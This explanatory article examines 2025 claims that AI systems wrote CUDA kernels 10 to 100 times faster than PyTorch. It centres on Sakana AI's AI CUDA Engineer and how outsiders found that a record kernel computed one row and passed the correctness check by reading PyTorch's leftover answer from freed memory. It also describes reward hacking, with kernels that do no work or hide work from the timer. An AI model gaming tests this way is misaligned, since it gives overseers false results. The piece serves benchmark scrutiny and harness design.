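# AI-generated GPU kernel speedup claims of 2025 and how they were corrected

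## What does it mean to say that an AI-written GPU kernel is 100 times faster?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the chip, such as adding two arrays or multiplying two matrices. Programmers write many kernels in CUDA, the programming platform of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Most AI researchers never write kernels and instead use PyTorch, a Python library with ready-made kernels for common operations. During 2025 several companies and research groups announced that AI systems could write much faster kernels than PyTorch's. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported speedups of 10 to 100 times for its AI CUDA Engineer. The meaning of such a figure depends on the code the new kernel is compared with, the method of averaging over tasks, the number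 format, and the program that checks and times the kernel.

Faster kernels save money because the same kernel runs again for every user request and every training step. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, roughly estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Few people can write them. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, and experts needed another two years to adapt it to NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs. AI labour is cheap by comparison. METR calculated that the cost of using OpenAI's o3-mini model to optimize a piece of PyTorch code was recovered once the code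 had run for about 27 hours on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

Much of the gain usually comes from moving less data. A GPU has a small amount of fast memory and a large amount of slow memory. When three operations run as three kernels, each one writes its result to slow memory and the next one reads it back. Combining them into one kernel, which programmers call fusion, avoids these intermediate writes and reads. A kernel can also be faster because it does less arithmetic. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, and the PyTorch code builds the whole diagonal matrix, nearly all zeros, before multiplying. Several models wrote a kernel that just scales each row, and Ouyang and colleagues measured a 13x speedup. A programmer could make the same change in one line of PyTorch, so the 13x reflects how wasteful the original code was at least as much as how good the kernel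 is.

### The baseline

Speedup is the running time of the old code, called the baseline, divided by the running time of the new kernel. A kernel that is 100 times faster runs in 1% of the baseline's time, so if the baseline takes 2 milliseconds, the new kernel takes 0.02 milliseconds. The speedup applies only to the operation the kernel performs. If that operation accounts for 5% of a program's running time, a 100x kernel shortens the whole program's running time by slightly less than 5%.

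PyTorch's default mode, PyTorch eager, runs operations one by one as the Python program reaches them. Pramodith B (2026) explains in *Are you using the right baseline for your kernel benchmarks?* that this is slow because the Python interpreter has to manage each operation and, without fusion, every intermediate result goes out to slow memory. Eager is still fast at matrix multiplication, because PyTorch passes that work to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library of hand-tuned linear algebra kernels. Fusion alone may therefore be enough to beat eager on a chain of six simple operations, but beating it on one large matrix multiplication requires a kernel faster than NVIDIA's own.

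PyTorch also has a built-in compiler, torch.compile, which fuses and optimizes operations. Using it takes one extra line of code, which makes it a natural baseline for speedup claims. Its speed depends on which of its several modes is used. Pramodith B timed 23 common workloads on an H100 at the large input sizes typical of training and prompt processing, and 18 at the small sizes typical of generating text one token at a time. The two best modes were nearly twice as fast as eager on the large inputs and about 1.7 times as fast on the small ones. On the small inputs, however, the two modes that use CUDA graphs were slower than eager. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the chip can replay with little launch overhead. That helps a program with many kernels, but each replay adds a fixed overhead (about 0.02 milliseconds in these tests), which is more than the launch time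 saved on a single small kernel.

Suppose eager takes 4 milliseconds, torch.compile takes 2 and the new kernel takes 1. The speedup is 4x over eager or 2x over torch.compile, and both figures are accurate. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) uses a stricter convention, dividing the fastest of several baseline times by the new kernel's time. Even the best torch.compile mode is a weaker baseline than the hand-written kernels that large AI companies run. METR estimates that such a company probably spends around five engineer-years optimizing each model architecture for use.

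### One figure for many tasks

An announcement usually covers dozens or hundreds of tasks, and its authors have to boil the speedups down to one number. Take ten tasks, nine with a speedup of 1.1x and one with a speedup of 100x:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest speedup | 100x |
| Arithmetic mean | about 11x |
| Geometric mean | about 1.7x |
| Median | 1.1x |

The arithmetic mean adds the speedups and divides by ten, so the one large value supplies nearly all of it. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. It suits ratios better, since a task that becomes twice as fast and a task that becomes twice as slow average to 1x, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25x. The median is the middle value, so the size of the outlier doesn't affect it. None of these is the overall speedup a user would see. If each of the ten tasks originally took 1 millisecond, the total falls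 from 10 milliseconds to about 8.2, a speedup of 1.22x.

METR's "average speedup" is a geometric mean. Using the best kernel that any model wrote for each task, METR reported an average speedup of 2.01x and a largest single speedup of 30x. An article about the experiment could truthfully lead with either number.

The average also depends on how failures are counted. METR counted a task as 1x when every attempt was slower than the original code, which is reasonable because a user would then keep the original. *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab post that presents the benchmark, reports speedups only for correct kernels. This is also reasonable, since a fast kernel that gives wrong answers is useless, but it means a system that solves only ten tasks out of a hundred can have a high average speedup over those ten.

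### KernelBench

Several of the 2025 announcements rest on KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, published in February 2025. It has 250 main tasks in three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution (the basic operation of image-recognition networks) or a layer normalization.
- Level 2 has 100 tasks with a short sequence of operations that a kernel could fuse, for example a convolution, then the addition of a bias, then ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.
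- Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, among them AlexNet, MobileNet and a small GPT.

(The benchmark paper also describes 20 Level 4 tasks, meant as a distant goal, but does not test them.) In each task, a model receives working PyTorch code and the exact shapes of its inputs, and has to write a faster replacement that gives the same output. It may choose which operations to replace and how.

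An evaluation harness, the program that runs and grades the kernels, then checks correctness by feeding five sets of random numbers to both versions and comparing the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the check with 100 sets on 100 generated kernels, and no kernel's result changed. Still, random testing cannot prove that two programs are equivalent, and KernelBench tests each kernel at only one input shape, so a kernel that passes may fail at any other shape.

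The two outputs need not match exactly. Computers round as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns for this reason that mathematically identical computations may not give identical bits. KernelBench's tolerance is 0.01, both absolute and relative, which amounts to this condition for every number in the output:

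$$|\text{new} - \text{reference}| \le 0.01 + 0.01 \cdot |\text{reference}|$$

If the correct value is 80, the kernel's output is allowed to be off by up to 0.81. For values close to zero, the allowed error is about 0.01, which can be larger than the value itself.

The harness then measures speed. This is harder than starting and stopping a clock because a GPU works asynchronously. The main program queues an operation and moves on without waiting for the GPU to finish it. PyTorch's *cuda.rst*, a page of the library's documentation, recommends recording markers on the GPU before and after the work, then waiting for the GPU to finish. KernelBench does this, running each version 3 times to warm up and 100 times for measurement. The speedup is the ratio of the mean times. GPU work can also be spread across several queues, called CUDA streams, which can run at the same time, so a timer that measures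 only one stream can miss work done on another.

The benchmark's main score, fast_p, combines both checks. It is the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p)$$

Here N is the number of tasks, and each task adds 1 to the sum if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. fast_0 is the share of kernels that are correct, fast_1 the share that are correct and faster than the baseline, and fast_2 the share that are correct and more than twice as fast as the baseline. A single huge speedup cannot distort this score. In the ten-task example, with all kernels correct, fast_1 is 100% and fast_2 is 10%.

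Whether a kernel counts as faster also depends on the baseline. With one attempt per task, kernels by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 beat eager on 12% of Level 1 tasks, and the same kernels beat torch.compile on 38%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gap to a small overhead that torch.compile adds, which matters more when the operation is tiny. On whole networks, where the compiler has many operations to fuse, torch.compile was harder to beat than eager. OpenAI's o1 beat eager on 12% of Level 3 tasks and torch.compile on 4%.

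### Number formats

A GPU can store numbers in formats that use more or fewer bits. The exponent bits set the range of sizes a format covers, and the mantissa bits set how closely spaced its numbers are. Four formats matter for the 2025 claims. One of them, TF32, is used only during multiplication. The numbers are stored in memory as ordinary FP32, and the chip rounds them just before it multiplies.

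| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Relative speed on an A100 | Peak on an H100 (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1x | 67 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 8x | about 495 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 16x | about 990 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 16x | about 990 |

The H100 peaks and the relative speeds for the A100, the previous generation, come from NVIDIA. For the last three formats, NVIDIA lists twice the peaks given here because its figures assume sparsity, a feature that skips certain zeros. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page notes that ordinary calculations reach half the listed speeds.

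Calculations on numbers with fewer bits run faster for two reasons. The GPU's Tensor Cores, which are circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, do many more multiplications per second when the numbers are shorter. A 16-bit number also takes up half as many bytes as a 32-bit one, so the same memory connection can deliver twice as many per second. TF32 gets only the first benefit.

The speedup from lower precision is large enough to be mistaken for better code. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, changing one setting cuts the time to multiply two 10,240-by-10,240 matrices on an A100 from 0.11 seconds in FP32 to 0.016 seconds in TF32, a speedup of about seven times. The relative error rises from 0.000039 to 0.0022. PyTorch leaves that setting off by default for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions. A TF32 or 16-bit matrix kernel timed against PyTorch's default can therefore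 appear several times faster without any improvement in the code.

KernelBench's tolerance often lets a kernel pass when it computes in lower precision. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, calls the threshold generous and says it is meant to allow for changes of precision. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a later benchmark with the same tolerance, mentions BF16 and even 8-bit numbers as optimizations it accommodates. Whether lower precision is acceptable depends on the use. NVIDIA trained dozens of networks in TF32 and found the same accuracy as in FP32, so for many purposes the lost digits don't matter. But METR points out that engineers in real applications may apply tighter tolerances, or judge a kernel by how well the whole model performs with it. In either case, a speedup measured between two different formats combines the gain from the code with the gain from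 the format.

### Speed as a score

Kernel writing suits automated search because a computer can grade each attempt within seconds or minutes. The simplest method is to show a model its own results. Ouyang and colleagues gave models their previous kernel, any error messages and, if the kernel was correct, its running time, then asked for a better one. When DeepSeek R1 also received a breakdown of where the time went, the share of Level 2 tasks on which its kernels ran faster than eager rose from 36% to 72% over ten rounds.

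METR's agent ran eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finished, the agent chose a new starting point from the attempts so far, based on their measured speedups. Most models got 300 attempts per task. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the model itself. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce kernels like the high-scoring ones.

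All of these methods use the score as a proxy for what people want, a kernel that does the operation faster. Reward hacking is scoring well on such a measure without doing what it was meant to reward. For kernels, this means code that passes the output check and gets a short measured time without computing the answer quickly. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, lists cases that its users had run into. Some are mild, such as a model that calls cuBLAS instead of writing a kernel. In others the speedup is not real, because the code does no work or does it outside the period or part of the GPU's activity that the timer measures.

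A search can end up exploiting measurement errors even if the model isn't trying to cheat. Suppose that one attempt in 300 happens to trigger a fault in the timing harness and gets a time near zero. A search that keeps the fastest kernel will keep that one, and a search that builds on its best attempts will produce more like it. Reinforcement learning would train the model to repeat the trick. The harder a system searches, the more likely it is that its fastest time is a measurement error, so the largest speedups most need checking by hand.

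## What did Sakana AI claim in February 2025?

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup with NVIDIA among its backers, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. In a post on X, reproduced by the AI newsletter The Current, the company promised kernels "reaching 10-100x speedup over common machine learning operations". The system uses existing language models to write a CUDA kernel that does the same job as ordinary PyTorch code, and then to improve it over many attempts. The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reports a much smaller typical gain, a median speedup of 1.34x across 250 tasks.

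The surviving version of the paper bears the date of the announcement but was revised later. In it, the authors thank a Twitter user who helped find a fault in their tests after the launch. Some of its figures may therefore be newer than the announcement.

### How the system works

PyTorch programmers usually write a network as a module, an object that stores its own weights. In the first stage, a language model rewrites the module as a plain function that receives the weights as inputs, and a program checks that both versions produce matching outputs on random inputs. In KernelBench's own tests, models had to translate modules directly into CUDA. Lange and colleagues found that models struggled with this direct translation, and they suspect the function helps because it makes every parameter visible. Only OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, converted all 50 whole networks in KernelBench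 to functions.

The second stage translates the function into CUDA. The evaluation harness compiles the kernel, runs it and compares its output with PyTorch's. If any step fails, another model call summarizes the error and the translating model tries again, up to ten times. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 63 of the 100 Level 1 tasks in ten independent attempts, and 89 when each attempt included the error from the previous one. All the models together translated 229 of the 250 tasks, or 91.6%. (In one passage Lange and colleagues attribute this rate to o1-preview alone, but their tables show 218 tasks, or 87%, for that model.) Most translations were slow at this stage. The median speedup of o1-preview's Level 1 kernels was 0.43x, so a typical one took more than twice as long as PyTorch.

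The third stage is an evolutionary search for faster kernels. In each of ten rounds, the system samples four new kernels, for a total of 40 per task. The proposals come from o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The prompt contains up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest to show which changes helped. It also includes output from profilers, which measure where a program spends its time. Some prompts use a method that Lange and colleagues call crossover, in which the system groups existing kernels into three clusters of similar code, picks the fastest from each, and prompts a model to combine their ideas in a new kernel.

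The optimization prompt also forbids any change of precision that could make the result incorrect, which rules out, at least on paper, the easiest way to gain speed from the number format. But the translation prompt shows that the harness compiles kernels with a "fast math" option, which allows faster, less exact versions of functions such as exponentials.

The optimized "kernel" for ResNet18, an image-recognition network, started as C++ code that calls PyTorch's own convolution and normalization functions. Lange and colleagues print this translated version, which ran at 1.04x. The search then added a custom kernel that merges one addition with the ReLU after it, which raised the speedup to 1.32x. Better thread layout and use of the chip's fast memory raised it to about 1.4x. The gain is real and useful, but it comes from fusing small operations around the convolutions.

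In the fourth stage, the system uses an archive of kernels it wrote earlier. It turns the PyTorch code of a new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, then finds the closest tasks in the archive and adds their kernels to the prompt. Lange and colleagues tried this on 15 tasks for which the translation stage had failed, and it produced working kernels for six. Three of those matched PyTorch's speed. The other three were correct but ran at 0.01x to 0.03x PyTorch's speed, or 30 to 100 times slower. The whole process cost an estimated $15 in model fees per kernel and took less than two hours.

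### Results on KernelBench

Lange and colleagues timed their kernels on an H100 against both PyTorch eager and torch.compile:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 100 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| At least as fast as eager | 63 | 93 | 30 | 186 |
| At least as fast as torch.compile | 69 | 61 | 19 | 149 |
| Median speedup over eager, all tasks | 1.13x | 1.54x | 1.29x | 1.34x |
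| Median speedup over eager, successes only | 1.52x | 1.63x | 1.42x | 1.52x |
| Median speedup over torch.compile, all tasks | 2.53x | 1.45x | 0.92x | 1.49x |

Lange and colleagues describe about 75% of the operations as optimized "better than torch", but they count any speedup of 1x or more as a success, including ties. Their charts show around 20 of these successes at 1.00x. One is an ordinary matrix multiplication whose speedup jumped from 0.22x to 1.00x during the search, as it would if the new code simply called cuBLAS. The median of 1.52x also excludes the 64 tasks on which the system failed or produced only slower kernels, so 1.34x is the better summary.

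The overall median speedup is higher against torch.compile than against eager because the compiler adds overhead on the tiny Level 1 operations, and Lange and colleagues recommend looking at Levels 2 and 3 for this comparison. On whole networks, their median kernel was slower than torch.compile, at 0.92x. For layer normalization, the optimized kernel had a speedup of 7.84x over eager but was slower than torch.compile, at 0.69x.

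The search mostly failed to speed up plain matrix multiplication. The best kernel for square matrices ran at 0.41x PyTorch's speed. Lange and colleagues attributed this to PyTorch's highly tuned and partly proprietary code, which the models would not have seen in training.

These are respectable results for an automatic system in early 2025, if the measurements are sound, but most are far below 10x. The paper's charts show that five of the 250 tasks reached 10x or more over eager: the multiplication by a diagonal matrix and four Level 2 tasks. Three of the five exceeded 50x, on tasks where the PyTorch code did far more work than the answer required. No whole network reached 10x over eager. In the 24 February issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 401*, Clark quotes Sakana AI as claiming in its announcement speedups "as high as 10—100x" over both native and compiled PyTorch kernels. The words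 "as high as" make the claim defensible as a description of the top 2% of tasks, but few readers would guess from it that the median was 1.34x.

The company also claimed that its kernels were up to five times faster than existing CUDA kernels in common production use. The paper's results tables compare the new kernels with PyTorch eager mode, torch.compile and earlier KernelBench solutions, so they don't test this claim directly. Eager mode calls production kernels for many operations, and the claim may rest on some of those, but it isn't clear which.

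### 381x and 147x

Lange and colleagues advertised their largest figures on the project's web page, with speedups of up to 381x for instance normalization and 147x for lower-triangular matrix multiplication. (Instance normalization rescales each channel of each image to a standard mean and spread. A lower-triangular matrix has only zeros above its diagonal.) They also listed the medians of 1.34x and 1.52x there.

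In the paper's main results, instance normalization has a speedup of 4.13x, about a ninetieth of the advertised figure. Lower-triangular multiplication is slower than PyTorch, running at 0.65x its speed with one variant of the search and 0.77x with another.

The triangular task also turns up in the paper's ablations, experiments that rerun a system with one component changed or removed to see how much it matters. Lange and colleagues report these speedups over eager for it, each from a search of 40 kernels:

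| What they varied | Speedup on the triangular task |
|---|---|
| Language models | one: 0.52x; two: 0.78x; four: 2.03x |
| Profiler feedback | none: 1.00x; NVIDIA's profiler: 0.44x; the same plus a code checker: 1.06x; PyTorch's profiler: 0.65x |
| Crossover | never: 0.49x; every four rounds: 0.65x; every two rounds: 4.41x |
| Examples from the archive | none: 0.65x; random: 0.44x; similar optimized kernels: 0.60x; similar unoptimized kernels: 1.19x |

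The highest figure is ten times the lowest. Other tasks in the same experiments varied much less, with ResNet18 staying between 1.29x and 1.43x and a max-pooling task between 1.18x and 1.43x. Lange and colleagues call the 4.41x remarkable (their text gives 4.51x) and present it as evidence for frequent crossover. One run on one task is weak evidence for that, especially when the task's results vary so much. A sudden jump could be a real discovery, since skipping the zeros makes a kernel faster all at once, or it could come from a kernel that exploits a flaw in the test. Readers can't tell which from the speedup alone. None of the ablation runs came close to 147x.

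Some arithmetic would have raised the same doubt about the advertised figure. Multiplying two full n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. If both are lower-triangular, the entry in row i and column j of the result needs only i − j + 1 of them, and everything above the diagonal is zero. The total is

$$\sum_{j \le i} (i - j + 1) \approx \frac{n^3}{6}$$

A kernel that skips every zero and is otherwise as efficient as cuBLAS would be about 6x faster. If it also broke the rule on precision and switched to a 16-bit format, whose peak rate on an H100 is about 15 times that of FP32, the speedup would be around 90x, assuming perfect use of the hardware and a baseline that already runs at the FP32 peak. The advertised 147x is higher still, which should have prompted someone to read the kernel. The 381x for instance normalization is also suspicious. The operation does little arithmetic, so its time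 on large inputs depends mainly on memory traffic, and a speedup that large would require PyTorch to be using memory bandwidth extremely inefficiently.

The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the web page preserves launch figures that were later removed from the paper. The revision seems incomplete. The paper still lists lower-triangular multiplication among the operations with "strong speedups" and includes its kernel among the highlighted discoveries, although the paper's chart shows it at 0.77x. The web page still carried both large figures in November 2025.

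The paper also contains smaller discrepancies. A table of highlights lists a 7.02x speedup over eager for a simple recurrent network, while the full chart lists 2.91x. For a Level 2 task that combines a 3D convolution, a normalization and a mean, the table lists 84.67x and the chart 128.51x. Lange and colleagues don't explain the differences, which may come from separate timing runs or different versions of the harness. I would not put much weight on the second digit of any individual speedup, or in some cases on the first.

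### The "verified" archive

Sakana AI also released the kernels under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. According to Lange and colleagues, the archive holds 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 are correct and 8,690 are faster than PyTorch's eager mode. Each entry includes the PyTorch reference code, profiling data, error messages and measured speedups. A companion site, Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, has pages for individual kernels, such as one for a layer-normalization kernel that shows the task and its reference code.

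The count of correct kernels is probably a little too high. The paper's table lists 13,134 incorrect kernels, but its breakdown of failures by cause (10,072 that didn't compile or run and 4,084 with wrong output) adds up to 14,156. The whole difference is in Level 3, where the failures add up to 3,271, exactly the number listed as correct. The correct and incorrect counts for that level seem to be swapped. If so, the archive has 16,459 correct kernels.

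Lange and colleagues titled the release "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset". "Verified" means that a kernel's output matched PyTorch's within a tolerance on test inputs, as measured by an automatic check. It doesn't mean that every kernel was mathematically proven correct or reviewed by an engineer. Lange and colleagues say they looked over their top kernels for accuracy and obvious cheating, but 17,000 kernels were too many to read by hand. The label is therefore only as reliable as the test harness, and readers soon found a memory fault in the harness that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

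Mistakes in the labels matter beyond the headline numbers because Sakana AI offered the archive as training data. Lange and colleagues suggest fine-tuning open models on it and using it for reinforcement learning, which would reward any fake speedups along with the real ones. But releasing the code made it practical for outsiders to check the claims, and errors would have been much harder to find if Sakana AI had published only a chart of speedups.

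### How the press carried the claim

Some coverage stayed close to the company's wording. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* on the electronics site Hackster, described the gain as applying to PyTorch operations. He noted that the biggest improvements came from fairly specific workloads, such as the diagonal matrix product at about 57x, and gave much lower figures of 7.02x, 1.4x and 1.24x for whole networks. He also reported that Sakana AI had thrown out some early results after the system cheated by reusing output from a previous PyTorch run. On 24 February he added an update saying the company had admitted further problems.

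The claim grew in other coverage. ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency*, citing a Nikkei Asia report, said that the system could speed up AI development and deployment by 10 to 100 times. By the time of the correction, TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* described the original claim as a speedup of up to 100 times in training certain AI models.

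Sakana AI had encouraged this reading by writing, in the announcement that Clark quotes, that it believed the technology would speed up both the training and the running of large models. But Lange and colleagues didn't test training. They optimized only the forward pass, which computes an output from an input, while training also needs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. They list this as a limitation. For the forward pass of a whole network, their median speedup over eager was 1.29x.

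## How did outsiders find that a record kernel was not doing the work?

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer on X at 01:28 UTC on 20 February 2025, and at 05:29 a user called main_horse reported a re-test of one of the record kernels, according to the time stamps in the posts' ID numbers. Sakana AI had listed a speedup of about 150x for the kernel, but main_horse timed it at three times slower than PyTorch. In a follow-up, main_horse reported that the kernel's output matched PyTorch's only if the PyTorch version ran first. A correct kernel computes its output from its inputs alone, so the order should make no difference. main_horse suspected that the kernel was somehow picking up PyTorch's answer from memory.

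At 09:44 Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that he had pasted the kernel's code into o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, and asked what was wrong with it. By his account the model found the error in 11 seconds. It also wrote a fix, and the fixed kernel gave correct answers but was still about three times slower than PyTorch. TechCrunch quotes Beyer's complaint that Sakana AI had run its benchmark "TWICE with wildly different results" and should have stopped to think. Repeated timings of one kernel on an otherwise idle GPU normally agree to within a few percent, so wildly different results mean that at least one timing measured something other than the kernel's work.

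o3-mini was also one of the four models that proposed kernels in Sakana AI's own search. The system did use a model to explain errors, but only after a kernel had failed to compile or had given a wrong answer. This kernel passed the check, so no model call ever looked for a mistake in it.

In the re-test, main_horse and Beyer tested one kernel for one matrix operation, and their result provides little evidence about the other tasks. TechCrunch described the result more broadly, as a threefold slowdown in model training.

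### The coding error

The task was to multiply two lower-triangular matrices. It is task 15 in KernelBench's Level 1, and Sakana AI's project page lists a 147x speedup for it. Lange and colleagues print a kernel for this task in an appendix of their paper. They don't give its speedup, but it contains an error that produces exactly the order dependence main_horse saw, so it is very probably the same kernel or a close variant.

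A CUDA kernel runs as a large number of copies, called threads, which the programmer groups into blocks. Each thread works out which part of the output belongs to it from its own number and the number of its block. The programmer can arrange blocks and threads in a line or in a two-dimensional grid, and in a grid each has a horizontal and a vertical number. The printed kernel expects a grid. It computes

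$$\text{row} = \text{blockIdx.y} \cdot \text{blockDim.y} + \text{threadIdx.y}$$

$$\text{col} = \text{blockIdx.x} \cdot \text{blockDim.x} + \text{threadIdx.x}$$

where blockIdx is the block's number, blockDim the number of threads per block in that direction, and threadIdx the thread's number within its block. But the code that starts the kernel arranges everything in a line, with one block for each row of the matrix and 256 threads in each block. In a line, the vertical block number and the vertical thread number are always 0. So every thread computes row 0.

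KernelBench's matrices for this task have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so the launch creates 4,096 × 256 = 1,048,576 threads. All are assigned to the top row, with column numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. The kernel checks that the column lies inside the matrix, and only 4,096 threads pass. One of them multiplies two numbers and stores the product in the top left corner. The other 4,095 store zeros to its right. These values are correct, because the top row of a lower-triangular matrix has only one entry that can differ from zero. The kernel never touches the other 4,095 rows, which hold 16,773,120 numbers. It does only one of the roughly 11.5 billion multiplications in a complete calculation.

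At the H100's peak FP32 rate, multiplying two full matrices of this size takes about 2 milliseconds, so a 147x speedup would reduce the time to 0.014 milliseconds or slightly more. For comparison, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives 0.013 milliseconds for KernelBench's original ReLU task, which was so small that launch overhead could dominate the measurement. The triangular kernel's time is about what one would expect from launching a kernel that does almost no work.

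The mistake probably arose when a model rewrote the body of a strided kernel for a two-dimensional layout and left the old launch code in place. The kernel still has "strided" in its description but contains no strided loop. In a strided design, each block takes one row and its 256 threads step through the columns 256 at a time, so a line of 4,096 blocks with 256 threads each is the right launch. According to a comment next to the new row formula, the kernel uses a two-dimensional layout for better occupancy (keeping more of the chip busy). Lange and colleagues' search alternated between writing whole new kernels and making smaller edits to existing ones, and a small edit could easily leave the kernel body and launch code inconsistent, a mistake human CUDA programmers also make.

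Launching a grid that covers the whole matrix fixes the kernel. Each thread then gets its own row and column and adds up the products for one entry. The result is correct but slow, even though the kernel skips the zeros and does only a sixth of the multiplications in a full product. cuBLAS copies small tiles of both matrices into fast memory and uses each number many times. The repaired kernel fetches two numbers for every multiplication and relies on the chip's caches to reduce the delay. If it takes three times as long as cuBLAS to do a sixth of the work, it multiplies at about an eighteenth of the rate.

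Lange and colleagues' revised figures agree with this. Their first translation of the task ran at 0.36x PyTorch's speed, so it took about 2.8 times as long. The KernelBench solution they compare it with ran at 0.49x.

A kernel that fills only one row should be fast in anyone's timing, so the printed code doesn't account for the slowdown main_horse measured before Beyer posted the repair. main_horse may have launched the kernel with a different layout, or the timing may have included overhead from outside the kernel. Beyer's figure is more useful because it comes from a version that does the whole calculation.

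### How old numbers passed the check

The kernel computed only one row out of 4,096, but it still passed the comparison with the correct answer because of the way PyTorch manages GPU memory.

Getting memory from the GPU's driver is slow, and giving it back can force the program to wait until the GPU has finished its work. PyTorch avoids both delays with a caching allocator, which keeps a pool of memory blocks. When a program no longer needs an array, the allocator marks its block as free and keeps it. The next time the program needs an array of about that size, it gets the same block again. The allocator doesn't erase the block in between, since clearing memory takes time and most programs overwrite it at once.

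In PyTorch, torch.zeros creates an array filled with zeros. torch.empty skips the filling and leaves whatever the memory already contained, and torch.empty_like does the same for an array with the same shape as an existing one. The printed kernel uses torch.empty_like for its output, which is normal practice and saves time, provided that the kernel then writes every entry.

A three-by-three example shows how the fault works:

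$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\2&3&0\\4&5&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7&0&0\\8&9&0\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7&0&0\\38&27&0\\74&57&18\end{pmatrix}$$

KernelBench's reference code multiplies the matrices with torch.matmul, then passes the product to torch.tril, which copies the lower triangle into a new array and puts zeros above the diagonal. Here, P is the block of memory that holds the product, and R is the block that holds the final result.

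| Step | Block P | Block R |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reference multiplies the matrices | 7 0 0 / 38 27 0 / 74 57 18, in use | |
| 2. torch.tril makes its copy | same numbers, in use | 7 0 0 / 38 27 0 / 74 57 18, in use |
| 3. The reference returns its result | same numbers, now free | same numbers, in use |
| 4. The new kernel gets its output array | same numbers, in use again | same numbers, in use |
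| 5. The new kernel writes 7 0 0 in the top row | same numbers | same numbers |
| 6. The harness compares P with R | all nine entries match | all nine entries match |

The kernel calculated one of the nine numbers and wrote two zeros. The other six were left over from PyTorch's own calculation.

### Why the right answer was still in memory

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab briefly describes this kind of fault as the harness reading the new kernel's output from memory that the reference code has already used for its own. That memory can't be the block holding the final reference output, because the harness has to keep that result until the comparison is over, and the allocator never hands out a block that is still in use. The new kernel must have received some other block that also contained the answer.

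In the triangular task, the intermediate product is such a block. It is the right size, it becomes free as soon as the reference returns, and it already equals the answer, because torch.tril has nothing to remove. The product of two lower-triangular matrices is always lower-triangular. Entry (i, j) of the product is

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

Here A is zero wherever k > i, and B is zero wherever k < j. Above the diagonal, i < j, so every k is either greater than i or less than j. Each term therefore contains a zero, and the sum is zero. The same holds for the mirror-image task, where every entry below the diagonal is zero, according to a comment in the kernel code on *1.14. Upper Triangular Matrix Multiplication*. If the reference for that task also trims its product, it leaves the answer in memory in the same way.

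KernelBench's test code runs the reference before the new kernel and keeps the reference's output in memory while the kernel runs. main_horse saw the kernel pass when the two ran in this order, so the leaked answer most likely came from the intermediate product. Sakana AI used its own harness, though, and described the fault only as a memory exploit in its evaluation code. If a harness runs the reference twice on the same inputs, perhaps once to time it and once to check the output, the memory holding the first result may be free by the time the new kernel starts, and the answer could have leaked from there instead.

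The number of kernels that could be affected depends on this difference. An intermediate array contains the final answer only when the last operation changes nothing, as in the triangular task, and most tasks aren't like that. For a convolution followed by ReLU, the freed array contains the convolution's output from before ReLU set the negative numbers to zero, so a kernel that returned it would fail. But if the harness itself leaves a finished result in free memory, every task is exposed.

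The leak also depends on what else is in the pool. If the harness repeats the check with new random inputs, the reference leaves a fresh, correct product in free memory, but the pool may also contain an output from the previous round, which has the right size but the wrong numbers. PyTorch uses the block with the lowest address among free blocks of equal size. A kernel that does no work can therefore pass one round and fail the next, depending on which block PyTorch assigns to its output. More rounds make the harness more likely to catch the fault but don't guarantee it.

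### Changing the order and filling the buffer

Running the new kernel first removes the source of the leak, because PyTorch hasn't calculated the product yet and no block of memory can contain it. In the three-by-three example, a kernel that received a block full of zeros would return 7 in the corner and zeros everywhere else, so the harness would find 38, 27, 74, 57 and 18 missing. The errors are just as plain in the real task, where the inputs are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. An entry near the bottom left corner is the sum of about 4,000 products of such numbers, so its typical size is around 60. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 plus 1% is far too small for a 0 to pass in its place.

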